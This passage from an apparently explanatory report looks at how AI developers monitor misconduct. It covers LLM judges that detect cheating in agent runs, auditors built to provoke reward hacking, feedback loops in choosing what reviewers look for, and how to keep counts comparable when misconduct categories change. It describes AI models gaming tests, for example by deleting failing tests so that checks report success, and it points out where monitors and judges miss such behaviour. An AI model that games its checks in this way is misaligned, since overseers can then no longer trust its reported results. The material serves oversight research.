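| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86.0% | 58.0% |

The examples helped the two weaker judges but harmed the strongest, which missed 42% of the cheating with them, up from 14%. GPT-4o-mini had the largest gain in AUC but still caught no cheating when false alarms were limited to 5%. It probably gave its highest score to more than 5% of the honest runs, so any threshold that flagged a run would have exceeded that limit.

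GPT-5.4-mini's detection rate fell much further than its AUC because the few honest runs with the highest scores set the threshold for detection. Suppose there are 100 honest runs and the developer can accept five false alarms. If the examples lead the judge to score six honest runs at 0.9, the threshold has to rise above 0.9, and the judge will miss every cheating run that scores 0.9 or less. The drop could mean that the judge gave cheating runs lower scores, gave honest runs higher scores, or both.

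Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples gave the stronger models little new information and may have anchored them on the listed patterns, making them reason less broadly. This would resemble the anchoring seen in people who review machine-suggested labels, but the researchers did not test the hypothesis. If it is right, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy should have fallen most on cheating unlike the six examples, but the published results don't separate those cases.

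Examples can also reduce accuracy on tasks that have nothing to do with misconduct. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that strong models usually did at least as well on reasoning problems without worked examples as with them. In one test in *Absurd World* (2026), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered every problem correctly without examples, but only 88% to 98% correctly with them, depending on the rules of the problem. Examples may have affected GPT-5.4-mini in the same general way, whatever they were about.

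The researchers tested the judges on a single benchmark and used one fixed set of examples, drawn from that same benchmark. The weaker judges' gains therefore show that examples can help with familiar kinds of cheating, but not whether they help or hinder with new ones. Before changing a judge's prompt, a developer could run the old and new versions on labelled cases that include misconduct the examples don't cover.

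### What an automated auditor is told

Developers also use AI auditors to provoke misconduct before it appears in ordinary use. In Petri, an open-source tool, an auditor model invents a situation and plays the user and the surroundings while a target model responds. Judge models then score the target's behaviour from 1 to 10. A developer that has discovered a new behaviour could describe it to the auditor.

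In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested how much such background material matters. One behaviour they studied was reward hacking, which here meant making a project's checks report success without doing the work. Some auditors received only the standard instructions. Others could also browse the code of a real software project, or read records of the target model's earlier attempts at ImpossibleBench tasks together with the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark. The table gives the average score over about 20 audits for each combination.

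| Auditor and target | Standard instructions | With real code | With records and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Most of the increase remained when the researchers supplied the abstract without the records. The abstract mentions an agent that deletes failing tests instead of fixing the bug, so the auditor may have needed only a short description of known misconduct to know what kind of situation to create.

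This affects how an overseer should interpret a trend in scores. If a developer gave GPT-5.6 Sol similar material between two audits of Grok 4.5, the score could rise from 1.7 to 6.1 even if Grok had not changed. The second score would better indicate what Grok can be pushed into doing, but the increase would not show whether its behaviour had got worse.

The effect was not general. The records and abstract made no clear difference when Slater and colleagues used another team's instructions for provoking reward hacking, and had no consistent effect on sycophancy or compliance with harmful requests. Under the other team's instructions, access to real code lowered reward hacking in three of the four pairings, perhaps because it narrowed the range of scenarios the auditor came up with or because the target cheats less in realistic situations. AI judges gave all the scores. Each audit also looked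 for one behaviour named in advance, so the study can't show whether a better-informed auditor overlooks other kinds of misconduct.

### When past finds decide where to look

A simple model makes it easier to study how counts affect attention. Suppose behaviours A and B are equally common, and reviewers have found two cases of A and one of B. A review is equally likely to succeed whichever behaviour it looks for. For each new review, the developer chooses the behaviour at random, with probability proportional to past finds, so A gets two thirds of the reviews on average.

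The next find will be a case of A with probability 2/3, which would make A's share of the finds 3/4. Otherwise it will be a case of B, and A's share will be 2/4. On average, A's share will be

(2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 2/4) = 2/3

The same thing happens at every later step. If A accounts for a of the n finds so far, its expected share after the next one is

(a/n) · (a + 1)/(n + 1) + (1 − a/n) · a/(n + 1) = a/n

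On average, the reviews don't correct the initial imbalance, even though the two behaviours are equally common. A third behaviour with no past finds gets no reviews, so its count stays at zero however common it is.

Mathematicians call this an urn model, after the process of drawing a ball from an urn and returning it with another of the same colour. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses an urn model to study software that sends police officers to areas with the most recorded crime. Officers discover crime only where they go, so the records partly reflect earlier patrols.

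In any one run, A's long-term share of the reviews is a random draw from a distribution that depends only on the starting counts. If A starts with two finds and the other category with one, the probability that A ends up with less than a share x of the reviews is x². A developer would have a 19% chance of eventually giving A more than 90% of its reviews, and a 25% chance of giving it less than half. If the starting counts were 20 and 10, the chance of A getting less than half would be only about 3%. Each new find changes the shares less as the counts grow, so an early imbalance becomes harder to reverse.

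If one behaviour is slightly more common, the model predicts that it will eventually get all the reviews, but this can take a very long time. Ensign and colleagues give the example of two areas where a patrol finds crime 10% and 11% of the time. Ignoring chance, the second area's count grows in proportion to the first area's count raised to the power 1.1. If the counts start equal, the first area's count would have to multiply by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, before the second area's count was nine times as large. When two behaviours are this close in frequency, early luck is a bigger concern for an overseer than the difference between them.

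The shift can be much faster if the system discards old finds. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland neighbourhoods over 1,000 days, using estimates of drug use and removing 1% of the records at random each day. The model eventually sent all patrols to one neighbourhood, although the estimates justified sending only 56.7% there. A developer who counts only recent finds could have the same problem, because a neglected behaviour's count can fall to zero and then cannot recover.

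Crimes that residents report weaken the effect, since they don't depend on where officers go. Complaints from users could do the same for AI monitoring. Suppose behaviour B is twice as common as behaviour A, and the developer gives equal weight to complaints and to what reviewers find. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, A would settle at about 27% of the reviews, although it makes up 33% of the cases. Without complaints, A would eventually get no reviews. But the formula assumes that people complain about both behaviours in proportion to how often they occur, which is unlikely if one of them is hard for users to notice.

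### Correcting for where reviewers looked

As a remedy, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding finds in proportion to how often officers visit an area. Suppose 90 reviews looking for A produce nine finds and ten reviews looking for B produce one. The developer keeps each find of A with a probability of 10% and each find of B with a probability of 90%, which leaves 0.9 of each on average. The average counts are then equal, correctly reflecting that the behaviours are equally common. In the simulations, this correction brought each area's share of patrols close to the right level.

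The correction can't help with a behaviour that nobody has reviewed, because there are no recorded cases to adjust. Reserving some reviews for randomly chosen records can help uncover it. If a developer makes 20 of its 100 monthly reviews random, and an undiscovered behaviour occurs in 2% of records, the random reviews have a 33% chance of including a case within a month and a 91% chance within six months.

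Making some reviews random means finding less misconduct. If targeted reviews uncover misconduct 10% of the time and random ones 4% of the time, making 20 reviews a month random means about 1.2 fewer finds a month. But the counts from the random sample don't depend on past finds, as long as the developer keeps them separate from the targeted counts. Hodoscope has a weaker safeguard. Its formula for reading lists gives most actions that aren't distinctive of a group a small weight instead of none, so they can still appear on the list.

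The urn model exaggerates the problem in some ways. It assumes that someone looking for one behaviour never notices another, but a person reading a whole transcript might. A judge that checks every record doesn't have to choose which ones to review, although its instructions still affect what it flags. The model also understates the problem by assuming that a review finds each behaviour at its true rate. Reviewers may recognise a familiar behaviour more easily than a new one, which would strengthen the loop.

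### Changing categories without losing the trend

A developer that acts on new discoveries has to revise its categories, which can make counts from before and after the change hard to compare, as happened with AIDS cases when the definition was widened in 1993. Statisticians can correct for much of this by classifying one set of cases under both the old and the new rules.

The United States did this when it changed how it classifies causes of death. In 1999 it moved from the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9), with about 5,000 categories, to the tenth (ICD-10), with about 8,000. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, describe how the national statistics centre took 1,852,671 of the 2,314,690 deaths from 1996, which already had ICD-9 codes, and coded them again under ICD-10. For each cause,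 they then calculated a comparability ratio:

C = deaths under ICD-10 / deaths under ICD-9

The ratio for pneumonia was 0.6957. Pneumonia often follows another illness or an injury, and under the new rules coders treated it as a consequence in many more cases, so they more often recorded the original illness or injury as the underlying cause. The ratio for Alzheimer's disease was 1.5536. ICD-9 had required a definite diagnosis and classified terms such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia" as presenile dementia, while ICD-10 counted any mention of Alzheimer's.

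Multiplying the last ICD-9 figures by the ratio makes them comparable with the first ICD-10 figures. The table shows the adjusted figures for Alzheimer's and for influenza and pneumonia, which official statistics combine. The 1999 figure for Alzheimer's comes from CDC (2001).

| | Influenza and pneumonia | Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in 1998 under ICD-9 | 91,871 | 22,725 |
| Comparability ratio | 0.6982 | 1.5536 |
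| Deaths in 1998, adjusted | 64,144 | 35,306 |
| Deaths in 1999 under ICD-10 | 63,686 | 44,536 |
| Apparent change | −30.7% | +96% |
| Change after adjustment | −0.7% | +26% |

Deaths attributed to influenza and pneumonia fell by almost a third, and nearly all of that fall came from the new rules. Without the double-coding, someone might have credited a vaccine or a mild winter.

The adjusted rise in Alzheimer's deaths is probably still too large, because the ratio was already out of date. Between 1996 and 1998, deaths recorded as presenile dementia rose from 11,877 to 15,672, while those recorded as Alzheimer's rose only from 21,397 to 22,725. Anderson and colleagues estimate that the ratio for 1998 was at least 1.69, which would reduce the rise from 26% to about 16%. An AI developer's ratios could go out of date faster, because its models and users can change within months.

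A ratio also shows only the net effect of a revision. If a category loses 500 cases and gains 500 others, its ratio is 1. *The impact on relative risk estimates of inconsistencies between ICD-9 and ICD-10* used about 2.3 million double-coded deaths and found that the sensitivity of ICD-9 categories ranged from 0.26 to 1.00, so for some causes the two revisions often disagreed about which deaths to include. CDC's *Comparability ratio* cautions that the ratios may not suit particular ages, races or sexes. Similarly, a ratio that a developer calculates from all its conversations may be wrong for a single language.

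Rare causes were the hardest to compare. The 1996 sample left out most of the records that the coding software could not process, and those records included many rare causes. The preliminary report also gives no ratios for causes with too few cases. A developer that double-codes a random sample will have the same difficulty with rare misconduct, and may need to add every known case to the sample.

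### How often to revise

Suppose a developer's judge flags 1,200 runs for cheating in March. In April the developer adopts a wider definition and the judge flags 1,650, an apparent rise of 38%. The developer then applies both definitions to the same random sample of March's runs. The judge flags 100 runs under the old definition and 150 under the new one, with 90 flagged under both. Multiplying March's original total by the ratio of 1.5 gives an adjusted total of 1,800, so cheating seems to have fallen by 8% from March to April.

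The sample is small, however, so the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.31 to 1.72, which means the true change could be anything from a 20% fall to a 5% rise. Double-coding has ruled out the 38% rise but can't establish that cheating fell.

These errors build up if the developer revises its categories often. After 12 monthly revisions, each with a ratio this uncertain, a comparison between the first month and the last could be wrong by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. This is a good argument for stable categories, since overseers need the same definition before and after a safety measure to know whether it worked. Stable categories also make it harder for a company to hide an unwelcome trend by redefining the category, and easier for outsiders to compare companies.

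Revision also takes a lot of work. Anderson and colleagues write that introducing ICD-10 took a team of specialists more than seven years in the United States alone. They still considered periodic revision essential, because medical knowledge and terminology change. Keeping ICD-9 would have kept the Alzheimer's series consistent, but the series would have left out thousands of deaths that doctors had linked to the disease. In CDC's *Mortality Declines for Several Leading Causes of Death in 1999* (2001), the director of the statistics centre says that such improvements allow the centre to measure the disease's impact more accurately.

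A developer can get most of the benefits of both updating its categories and keeping them stable by separating discovery from counting. Reviewers could add new behaviours to a provisional list at any time and investigate them immediately, while the official categories changed only once or twice a year. Each change would come with a double-coded sample. A dangerous behaviour might justify an earlier change, but the developer could usually add it as a separate category and leave the existing definitions alone.

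A developer that has kept its old transcripts can avoid the accumulated error by applying the newest categories directly to a sample from each earlier month. This also shows whether a newly named behaviour was present before anyone noticed it. The developer should use the same judge model for every month. It should also do any double-coding before it retires the old judge, because afterwards it may be unable to apply the old categories as that judge did.
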